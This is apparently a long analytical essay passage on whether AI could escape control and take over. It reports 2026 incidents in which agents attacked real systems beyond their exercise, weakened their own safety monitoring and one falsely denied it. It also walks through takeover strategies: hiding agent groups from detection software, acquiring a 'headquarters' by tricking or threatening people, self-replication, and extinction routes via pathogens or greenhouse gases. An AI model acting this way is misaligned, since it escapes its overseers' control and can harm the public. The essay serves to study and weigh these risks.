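### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. In each case, the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

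Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, cooperation between agents or attempts to hide. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the case with clearer signs that it was not, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

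In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that what the models wrote about their beliefs did not justify such a strong claim. The same caution applies to the Hugging Face agents. Their written reasoning contained little about deceiving humans, but that does not prove that thoughts of deception had no influence on them.

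OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more that bear directly on human control. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

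Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported the finding closest to Grace's exception about pretence. Its *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its behaviour in training would affect later versions of itself. Omohundro and Bostrom had both predicted that AI would try to protect its goals, but GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo is concerned that a model with bad goals could reason in the same way.

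Some critics think talk of goals is misleading. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the Hugging Face incident on neglect of basic engineering. Khlaaf argues that describing the agents as autonomous makes OpenAI's products look powerful and excuses the company. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, adds that words such as "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience.

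OpenAI's own results support much of Khlaaf's criticism. The company had not applied the safeguards that protect its customers, and in later tests its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the standard ChatGPT setup. Better engineering would have contained the behaviour, but it would not explain why the agents behaved this way. Hundreds of them worked for days on something nobody had asked for and many of them had described as off limits. They did it to pass a test, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that they were seeking power over people.

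### Unplugging the data centre

Gil lists "You can always unplug the data center" among the claims he considers true in the short run. People can unplug an AI system only if they know something is wrong, can reach every copy, and are willing to do without it.

Switching off an AI system is easiest when it runs at one known site. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. After OpenAI discovered what had happened, it stopped the remaining tests and locked away the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to a reporter's notes quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model is now permanently deactivated. The model itself was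 still on OpenAI's computers, although the agents had reached those of other companies.

A system that had copied itself to many places would be much harder to stop. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI could do this. It divided the job into four parts: getting resources, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, running the copy on new computers, and keeping it running. The researchers gave five leading models 86 tasks based on these parts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent computers and copy weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last, so the researchers concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat.

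In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested made a working copy of themselves. But these systems already had access to their own files and to a suitable computer, so the test didn't measure whether they could steal protected weights or find somewhere to run them. The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in the real world.

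In the incidents of 2026, which were not replication tests, agents carried out some of the steps needed for replication outside a laboratory. Mythos 5 looked for money and opened accounts, and the Hugging Face agents held on to other people's servers for days. No model in the cases OpenAI or Anthropic described set up a working copy of itself on outside computers. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form lasting networks beyond their operators' reach. Such a network would still need people to maintain its hardware, unless machines could do that work.

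An off switch is also useless while nobody knows they need it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving each other messages during training on 12 May. One of its teams noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp its importance. They accidentally wiped the agents' message board while making repairs, and the agents had built another by 8 July. The alert that finally led to an investigation came on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

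This failure was avoidable. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

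Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how a hidden group of AI agents could become permanent without ever leaving its developer's computers. The group might keep running secretly inside an AI company, interfere with the software meant to detect it, and recruit each new model the company built. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company, and eventually of the governments and armed forces that relied on its products. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks AI agents will probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months of August 2026, and that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover.

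That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and the later steps are much less certain than the first. The July agents left more than a million entries on a message board that investigators could read. A hidden group would have to stay secret for months or years from staff who now know what to look for, and each new model would have to join the group instead of reporting it. Cotra replies that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people and could have hidden much better if they had tried.

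People might also find a dangerous system and decide not to stop it. OpenAI did pause part of its training and keep its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant cost, but the model at fault was an internal research system with no customers. Switching off a model that millions of people used at work would cost far more, and the company would have to weigh that certain loss against a danger that might be a false alarm. Its rivals would also gain from the pause unless they stopped too.

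## How much harm could AI do without a body?

An AI system that people failed to switch off would still need some way to affect the physical world, because it is software. Gil expected robots to provide one. Others argue that AI could do enormous damage, or even take control, using only the computers and people that already exist. The answer may differ for a catastrophe, a takeover and extinction.

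### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity. He considered only whether AI would win if it attacked people, not why it would attack. Bostrom had imagined an AI with powers far beyond ours, but Karnofsky thought that AI systems no cleverer than people would be dangerous enough if there were a great many of them and they worked together. He compared them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who could reach Earth only through the internet. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, returned to the subject in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

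These AI systems could earn money from financial trading, research or remote work, and spend it on computers to run more copies. They would also need somewhere safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls a "headquarters". He suggests several ways to get one:

- AI systems could pay, trick or threaten people into renting servers and buying property in their own names.
- They could appear to be working for a company while secretly using its servers for their own projects.
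- They could make a deal with a government, or defend some territory with military drones that people had already put under their control.

From this base, the AIs could recruit more people, break into computers around the world and develop weapons. Governments might hesitate to attack the base if the AIs could do serious damage in return, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Governments might also be unsure how serious the threat was, since people would legally own the property.

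Running fewer AI systems would not remove the danger. If people used only a little of the world's computing power for AI, an escaped system would find plenty of hardware and little competition for it. It could hack enough servers to make some copies of itself, then recruit people to rent more servers.

Karnofsky argues that AI could begin a takeover without robots and acquire them later. The headquarters eventually builds them, and in the version he considers most likely, businesses and armies have already connected AI to large numbers of machines. If he is right, Gil's ban on advanced robotics would have to work even against AI systems with money and human allies.

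### How many copies could run?

Karnofsky's argument relies on numbers, and his estimate starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing than running it. Using figures adapted from a report by Cotra, he assumed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 calculations a second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run the system for:

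10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces and at least 5% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies running at once would depend on how many chips the developer had. If it had enough to finish the training in a year, those chips could run about 300 million copies. *Counting AGIs*, a collection of similar estimates, treats 100 days as a typical training time, and the chips needed to finish that quickly could run more than a billion.

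The result is very sensitive to the two inputs:

| Assumptions | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 300 million |
| Running a copy takes 10 times as much computing | 30 million |
| Running a copy takes 100 times as much computing | 3 million |
| Training takes only 5 × 10^26 calculations | 160,000 |

If running the AI took ten times as much computation as Karnofsky's figure, it would match Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, 10^15 calculations a second. The smallest training figure in the table equals the largest training run listed by Epoch AI, that of Grok 4. Epoch found that the computation used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that would bring it to 10^30 calculations in just under five years. *Counting AGIs* projects that electricity shortages will delay this until about 2034. If developers reached human-level AI sooner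 and with less training, they would also have fewer chips to run it on.

Another problem for the estimate is that reasoning models need more computing every time someone uses them. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if a company reached human-level AI by using 100 times as much computing for each task, its training chips could run only a hundredth as many copies. The first such systems might cost more than the people they could replace, in which case they could not pay for their own expansion, and researchers would have some time to study them.

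This respite could be short. If running costs fell tenfold each year, a 100-fold cost gap would close in two years. Companies can also use a slow, expensive model to train a cheaper one that gives similar answers.

Estimates for existing models are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) calculated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, each day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would match that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which reduces the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

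Combining these methods gave a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Comparing OpenAI's computing power with the human brain's gave only about 100,000. These figures cover only work that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

They also cover only the chips OpenAI used to run its models for customers, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for all purposes by the end of 2025. If all of them had run GPT-5, the estimate of 7 million workers would have risen to about 25 million. Faster AI could do still more work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent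 AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

An AI might also run on chips its developer doesn't own. In a comment on *Counting AGIs*, Steven Byrnes argues that a company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid almost everyone else for rented computers. An AI that escaped might spread to the same machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top companies, so the company and the escaped AI would both have plenty of room to expand.

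The low estimates matter for Karnofsky's argument because people would have more time to notice a smaller group of AI workers. Hundreds of millions of them might rival humanity as soon as their training ended. A hundred thousand would be more like a large intelligence agency, and would have to grow a great deal before they could challenge the rest of the world.

### Would the copies work together?

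Large numbers of AI systems are only dangerous in this way if they share an aim. Karnofsky expects systems trained by similar methods to have more in common with one another than with people. But if they do different jobs for different owners, their aims could be as varied as ours. The Hugging Face agents organised themselves without being asked, but they were all trying to pass the same test, and even then some refused to join the attack.

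Making money could also be harder than one would expect from the numbers. As Grace pointed out, an AI's pay would normally go to its owner. Millions of new remote workers would also drive down their own pay by competing with one another.

Karnofsky accepts that people would probably see warning signs, but he doubts that these would save them, because in civil wars and revolutions, people who have been waiting for an opportunity can start fighting very suddenly. However, a civil war divides people who want different things, whereas nearly everyone would have a reason to oppose an AI takeover. The AI systems would therefore have to stay hidden, or keep their opponents divided, until they were strong enough to win. Karnofsky shows how they might do this but gives little reason to think that they would usually succeed.

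### RAND's study of extinction

Karnofsky counts enslaving people as a defeat, so his argument does not require AI to kill everyone. The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines whether AI could accomplish that harder task. Like Karnofsky's argument, it leaves aside whether AI would try.

Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes in Scientific American that the three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered to wipe out. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill everyone.

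RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not cover all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. But AI might still help start a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, or if it deceived officials or broke into the systems they rely on. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, RAND considered deception and unauthorised access serious risks.

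RAND could not determine whether engineered pathogens were a likely extinction threat, but could not rule out that they were. The researchers thought such pathogens might kill nearly everyone they infected. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them after society had collapsed.

**Geoengineering** means deliberately changing the climate. RAND researchers concluded that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles, but that huge quantities of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They were unsure how AI would help to bring it about. Anyone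 who tried would have to hide a vast industrial operation from international monitoring.

The study's findings are therefore less reassuring than its starting hypothesis. It found one method that could physically work and another that it could not rule out, although both would be extremely difficult. It considered each method mainly by itself, but acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine them and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, even a natural one.

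### RAND's four requirements

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they would help it and not discover its plan;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI without all four would fail. None of them requires superintelligence by definition, and only the last clearly requires machines that can replace human labour. An AI could control a chemical plant by hacking its computers or persuading its staff. RAND says an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world, so Karnofsky's route through people is still possible.

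In the three scenarios RAND studied, an AI would have to aim for human extinction, because killing the last survivors would take deliberate effort. It might do so as a step towards another goal or because a person told it to. But an AI that already controlled heavy industry might make the planet uninhabitable without aiming to, by expanding factories and mines without regard for people.

An AI would most need to outlast people if it used pathogens, because it would have to keep looking for survivors after the power stations lost their staff. It would need this less with geoengineering, because gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries would keep heating the planet whether or not the AI was still running. According to The Sociable, the minimum capabilities RAND listed for the geoengineering scenario were organising the manufacturing, hiding it and having the objective, and did not include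 surviving without human maintainers. So Vermeer's claim that an AI would always need all four capabilities may be too strong.

Vermeer does not think a highly uncertain risk of extinction would justify giving up the benefits of AI. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and researching AI safety. Most of these measures would also help against a human attacker, but they would do less to stop an AI that took control without using nuclear weapons, greenhouse gases or pathogens.

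### Control before extinction

In its reply to Vermeer, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND should have studied how an AI could seize power rather than how it could kill everyone. People who seize power rarely kill all their new subjects, because they only have to make resistance seem hopeless. In May 1940 German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of about 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that took control by killing a similarly small share of people could then take as long as it needed to kill the rest.

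The Observatory is right that conquest can take far less killing than extinction. But the bombing of Rotterdam is a poor guide to how easily an AI without a body could conquer people. Germany already had an army in the country to occupy it, and the Dutch could see that more bombing would follow. An AI would have to find people willing to enforce its orders. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still fighting Germany. If humanity were permanently disempowered, nobody would be able to intervene.

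The Observatory suggests that an AI could make up for having no army by spreading propaganda, or by stealing money and hiring people who did not know what they were working on. It also objects to RAND's choice of methods, since a superintelligence might find one the researchers had not imagined. This is possible, but it is not evidence that such a method exists.

In RAND's scenarios, an AI has to hide until it has done enough to kill everyone. An AI that had already taken control could work openly and direct people to build whatever it needed to survive without them. It would still have to meet RAND's four requirements to cause extinction, but it could meet some of them after people had lost the ability to stop it.

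### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace founded, presents the case that an AI would destroy itself if it killed everyone in a world like today's. The group was responding to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had suggested that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

An AI without a body would need people to run power stations and replace broken parts. The chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on specialised companies in many countries. Engineers learned much of the necessary knowledge on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed these people would first lose its electricity, and later its chips as they wore out.

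A very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself. But it could not be sure of succeeding until it had tried, and AI Impacts argues that a practice run would be much easier to detect than a lie. An AI that could hide its aims would still struggle to hide a chip factory it was running without people. General-purpose robots would help the AI, but even a robot with hands as good as ours would have to learn each trade.

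This is a good argument against expecting an AI that plans far ahead to cause sudden extinction while machines still depend on people. A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that the argument makes the problem look harder than it is, because it does not consider how an AI would try to solve it. There are at least three ways around the argument.

An AI could keep people alive and rule them so that they maintain its machines. AI Impacts accepts this but notes that the AI would need cooperation from specialists all over the world, which would be harder to get than help from a small, chosen group. An AI that controlled governments might get this cooperation more easily, because most engineers could keep working for their usual employers without having to know who was really in charge.

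An AI might not care whether it kept running. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would probably lack long-term goals, and so would have less reason to seek power. This reply holds for an AI that would kill people to get their resources, because it would have to keep running to use them. It fails if extinction is itself the goal, perhaps because a malicious person chose it, since that AI would have nothing left to do once everyone was dead. AI Impacts acknowledges that people sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI could do something similar.

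An AI might survive by salvaging what people left behind. Suppose everyone has died, and an AI as clever as von Neumann is running on a computer with its own solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The electricity grid would fail within days or weeks, but solar panels can last for decades. The robots could collect panels and chips from houses and data centres, and build more robots out of scrap. To make new chips, the AI could use slower and simpler methods than the modern chip industry, which aims for low costs, and it could take as long as it liked.

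Whether this worked would depend on how many working robots each robot built before it broke down. With an average of 1.1, the population would grow to about 2.6 times its original size in ten generations, while an average of 0.9 would shrink it by about two-thirds. Robots that other machines had built from old car parts might be clumsier than the originals, so the average could fall over time. Nobody has tested anything like this, and an AI that cared about its future would be safer waiting until it could support itself.

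Salvage would reduce the number of robots an AI needs at the start, but not to zero. To be what Cotra calls self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand itself with no human labour, the AI would still need some machines that can act in the physical world.

### Nanotechnology and ordinary robots

People disagree about this partly because they imagine different machines. Yudkowsky's scenario relies on nanotechnology, in the form of microscopic robots that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. According to Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, this would let an AI build the robots secretly within weeks, kill everyone before they could respond, and then run on a new kind of computer that needed neither people nor the electricity grid.

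Ordinary robots have none of these advantages. People could see the factories and attack them. The AI would still run in a few data centres with vulnerable power supplies, and other AI systems might catch up while it was building the robots. But nanotechnology of this kind does not exist, and many people doubt both that it is possible and that AI will become intelligent enough to invent it. If each of these conditions had a 10% chance of being true, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1%.

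Turchin therefore describes a scenario that needs neither. An AI first takes over one country by working through human leaders, for example as an adviser to a politician who wins an election. It then uses that country to build robots, which build more robots. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with the country's weapons and its own. He suggests that building the robots might take about a year and that the main difficulty would be chip factories.

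That year is the weakest part of the scenario. Turchin says the robot economy would have to grow until it was about as large as the whole world economy, but he gives no calculation to show that it could do so in a year. He admits that it would be hard to hide, and that the country would be most vulnerable to attack while building it. Other AI systems might also take over other countries in the meantime. The scenario depends on governments overlooking an enormous construction project, though it doesn't require a scientific miracle.

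### What AI could do without robots

These arguments concern different outcomes, and people often use one word for all of them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "p(doom)" is shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people who use it mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. An AI without robots would have very different prospects of causing each:

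| Outcome | Could AI cause it without robots? | Would AI have to outlast its human helpers? |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe from which people recover | Yes, by persuading people or hacking the systems they use | No |
| A takeover that leaves people alive | Possibly, by ruling through people | No, but it would need their continued work |
| Extinction, after which the AI also fails | Possibly, but with great difficulty | Only if it had to pursue survivors |
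| Extinction, after which the AI keeps running | No, unless another technology replaced human labour | Yes |

The strongest case is that an AI without a body could cause a catastrophe. It would need to fool the right people or break into the right system, and it would not matter if the AI stopped working soon afterwards. AI agents have already broken into real computer systems, although the harm so far has been small.

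A takeover would be much harder, since the AI would have to gain power and then keep it. While it depended on human workers, they could strike or sabotage its machines, and might win back control. But dictators also depend on other people's labour, and some have stayed in power for decades. An AI would not grow old, so people might never get the opportunity for change that usually comes with a dictator's death. People could also lose control gradually, without an attack or a sudden takeover.

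Human extinction that also destroyed the AI would require a harm that reached even isolated communities, which RAND's study suggests would be difficult. An AI with long-term plans would be unlikely to choose this outcome because it would need people to survive, but an AI could still cause it if it were following a murderous instruction or had misjudged its ability to survive without them.

In Turchin's view, only an AI that wanted to rule a world without people would need robots. Even that AI could start without robots, by ruling through people and ordering them to build the machines that would replace them. People might not know what they were building, and they would be safe from deliberate extermination only while the AI still needed them.

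## What would robots and automated industry add?

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a test for AI self-sufficiency: if everyone suddenly died, could the remaining AI systems keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely? Intelligence alone would not be enough to pass. An AI that knew how to run every power station could still fail if the stations had relied on human workers and no robots were ready to replace them.

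### What a self-sufficient AI would need

To pass Cotra's test, AI systems and their machines would have to:

- run and repair the power grid, and build new power stations as they expanded;
- mine raw materials, including the very pure quartz that goes into silicon;
- turn the silicon into chips, and construct data centres to hold them;
- build and control the robots that do this physical work;
- repair whatever breaks and find substitutes for whatever runs out.

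Better software could postpone some of this work, because more efficient AI systems could run more copies of themselves on the chips they already had. Cotra expects those gains to run out eventually. Over longer periods, the machines would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories and with rare hazards such as geomagnetic storms. She says today's AI systems clearly lack the abilities needed for all this.

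### How soon could it happen?

In their Asterisk conversation, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee and Cotra first disagree about whether hardware or software limits robots more. Lee thinks robot hands are far behind human ones. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger obstacle. If she is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful.

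Lee worries even more about durability and repair. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, but a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. If its elbow motor wears out every week, nobody will buy it, however good its hands are. Six years before the conversation, Lee saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

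Lee expects that producing 100 million or a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years after somebody builds a good prototype. Cotra would extrapolate from production growth once it was clearly under way. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably but says reliability improves less predictably. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to forecast when it would reach 99.99%.

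Another difficulty is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because chip factories cannot keep up with demand, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

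Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and hiring a person to do the rest. Output could then grow enormously without AI becoming self-sufficient. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing around the same time. She also thinks a superintelligence might bypass robots by inventing tiny machines based on biology.

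Both forecasts are personal judgements. Lee's examples are a useful warning against trusting demonstrations, but human engineers developed those products. Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will become far more capable and help with the work. Delivery robots also offered thin profit margins, while AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own supply chain. Cotra doubts that regulation or other practical barriers would delay that automation by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

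### AI that directs human workers

AI could get much of the benefit of robots by telling people what to do. Cotra asks Lee about an AI population that relies on unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee expects at least millions, because the jobs that robots cannot do are scattered around the world. For example, if the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machinery jams.

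Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to measure and track the number. An AI that needed 20 million workers would struggle to threaten or bribe them all in secret. If it needed only 2,000, a small group of willing or frightened helpers could keep it running. People could therefore lose most of their bargaining power long before machines took over every job.

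### The industrial explosion

If robots could build more robots and the factories to make them, growth in physical production could compound. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) and divide it into three stages. They expect it to start after an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because copying software is far faster than building a factory.

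In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold, but only once. They assume that workers become twice as productive, that better organisation triples firms' output, and that the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. Together these give a factor of 12, which they round to 10. The estimate leaves out materials and energy, although building ten times as many cars also takes about ten times as much steel.

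In the second stage, robots replace human workers and build more robots. The world's robot population took six years to double most recently, but Forethought estimates that the doubling time could fall to about one year. It reaches this figure in two ways:

- US manufacturers add about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of buildings and equipment they use. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
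- A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the usual speed could do $240,000 worth of work, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Adding the cost and delay of new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and replacing paid designers and managers with AI brings it back to about one.

These calculations are rough, and the appendix that contains them ends with a more cautious figure of "a few years". Growth could then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Suppose the cost halves after every three doublings, as it has across the economy as a whole, and each halving of the cost also halves the doubling time. If the number of robots initially doubles in a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. The number of robots grows 512-fold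 in just over five years. For this to happen, factories, power stations and everything else robots depend on would have to become cheaper at the same pace.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Forethought suggests that microscopic machines might double in number within days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?* Animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they don't have to manufacture computer chips to do so. The comparison gives a possible upper limit on speed, but little evidence that anyone could reach it.

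### Binder's calculation

The second stage does not need such speculative technology. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work using existing production methods. It assumes that AGI exists but does not improve itself into a superintelligence.

Binder uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from the others. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Other tables show how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. From all these tables, Binder calculates how fast the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything it made.

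With only one industry, the calculation would be:

growth rate = (1 − a − d) ÷ b

For each dollar of output, a is the value of the materials and services used up, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and b is the value of the equipment needed to produce that output each year. If, to use made-up numbers, a is 0.50, d is 0.08 and b is 0.70, each dollar of output leaves 42 cents to invest, and each extra dollar of yearly output requires 70 cents of equipment. Output then grows at a rate of 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.6 a year, doubling about every 14 months. Binder's version calculates the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth.

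Wages do not appear in the formula because machines do the work. Today, building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could build both the factories and the robots to staff them. Binder finds that such an economy's output could double roughly every year.

His more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the result changes as he adds more costs. In this table, each row includes the costs in the rows above it:

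| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with factories used as today | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

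Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 when robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing power. Even then, growth would be far faster than in any large economy today. When the third part of the series also allows production methods to change to suit machines, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

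Suppose automated industry starts at 1% of today's total output. To match today's whole economy, it would have to grow a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. That would take 6.6 years if output doubles every year, or 13.3 years if it doubles every two. At the faster rate, automated industry would produce only a tenth of today's output after 3.3 years and half after 5.6 years, so people who waited until it looked large would have little time left to respond.

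The same arithmetic counts against Turchin's scenario, in which one country's robot economy matches the rest of the world's in about a year. If it started at 1% of that size, it would have to double every 55 days.

### The slow start

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today, but about 17% of output in his fastest-growing economy. Someone would first have to build the missing factories, and the machine tools for building them are scarce.

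The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this build-out without allowing living standards to fall. In the model, output of metals and machinery doubles within months because it starts low. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations are expensive. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to become useful, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With factories running day and night, the modelled economy has 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

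This model counts time from when AI can do all the work, not from today. Some people expect a much faster build-out. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that a superintelligence could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, as governments converted factories for wartime production. In Binder's model, reusing some existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, but the model does not include a superintelligence that invents better methods.

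In a simpler version of Binder's model, automated industry would match the existing economy in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into it each year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. This is a problem for Gil's proposed ban on advanced robots, because a small group that defied the ban could catch up with a large industry within a decade or so.

Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the most advanced chip factories may be too complex to double every year, no matter how much is spent. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but he accepted that broad industry categories could hide a bottleneck. This matters because a single missing machine can stop a production line, even if it accounts for little of the total spending.

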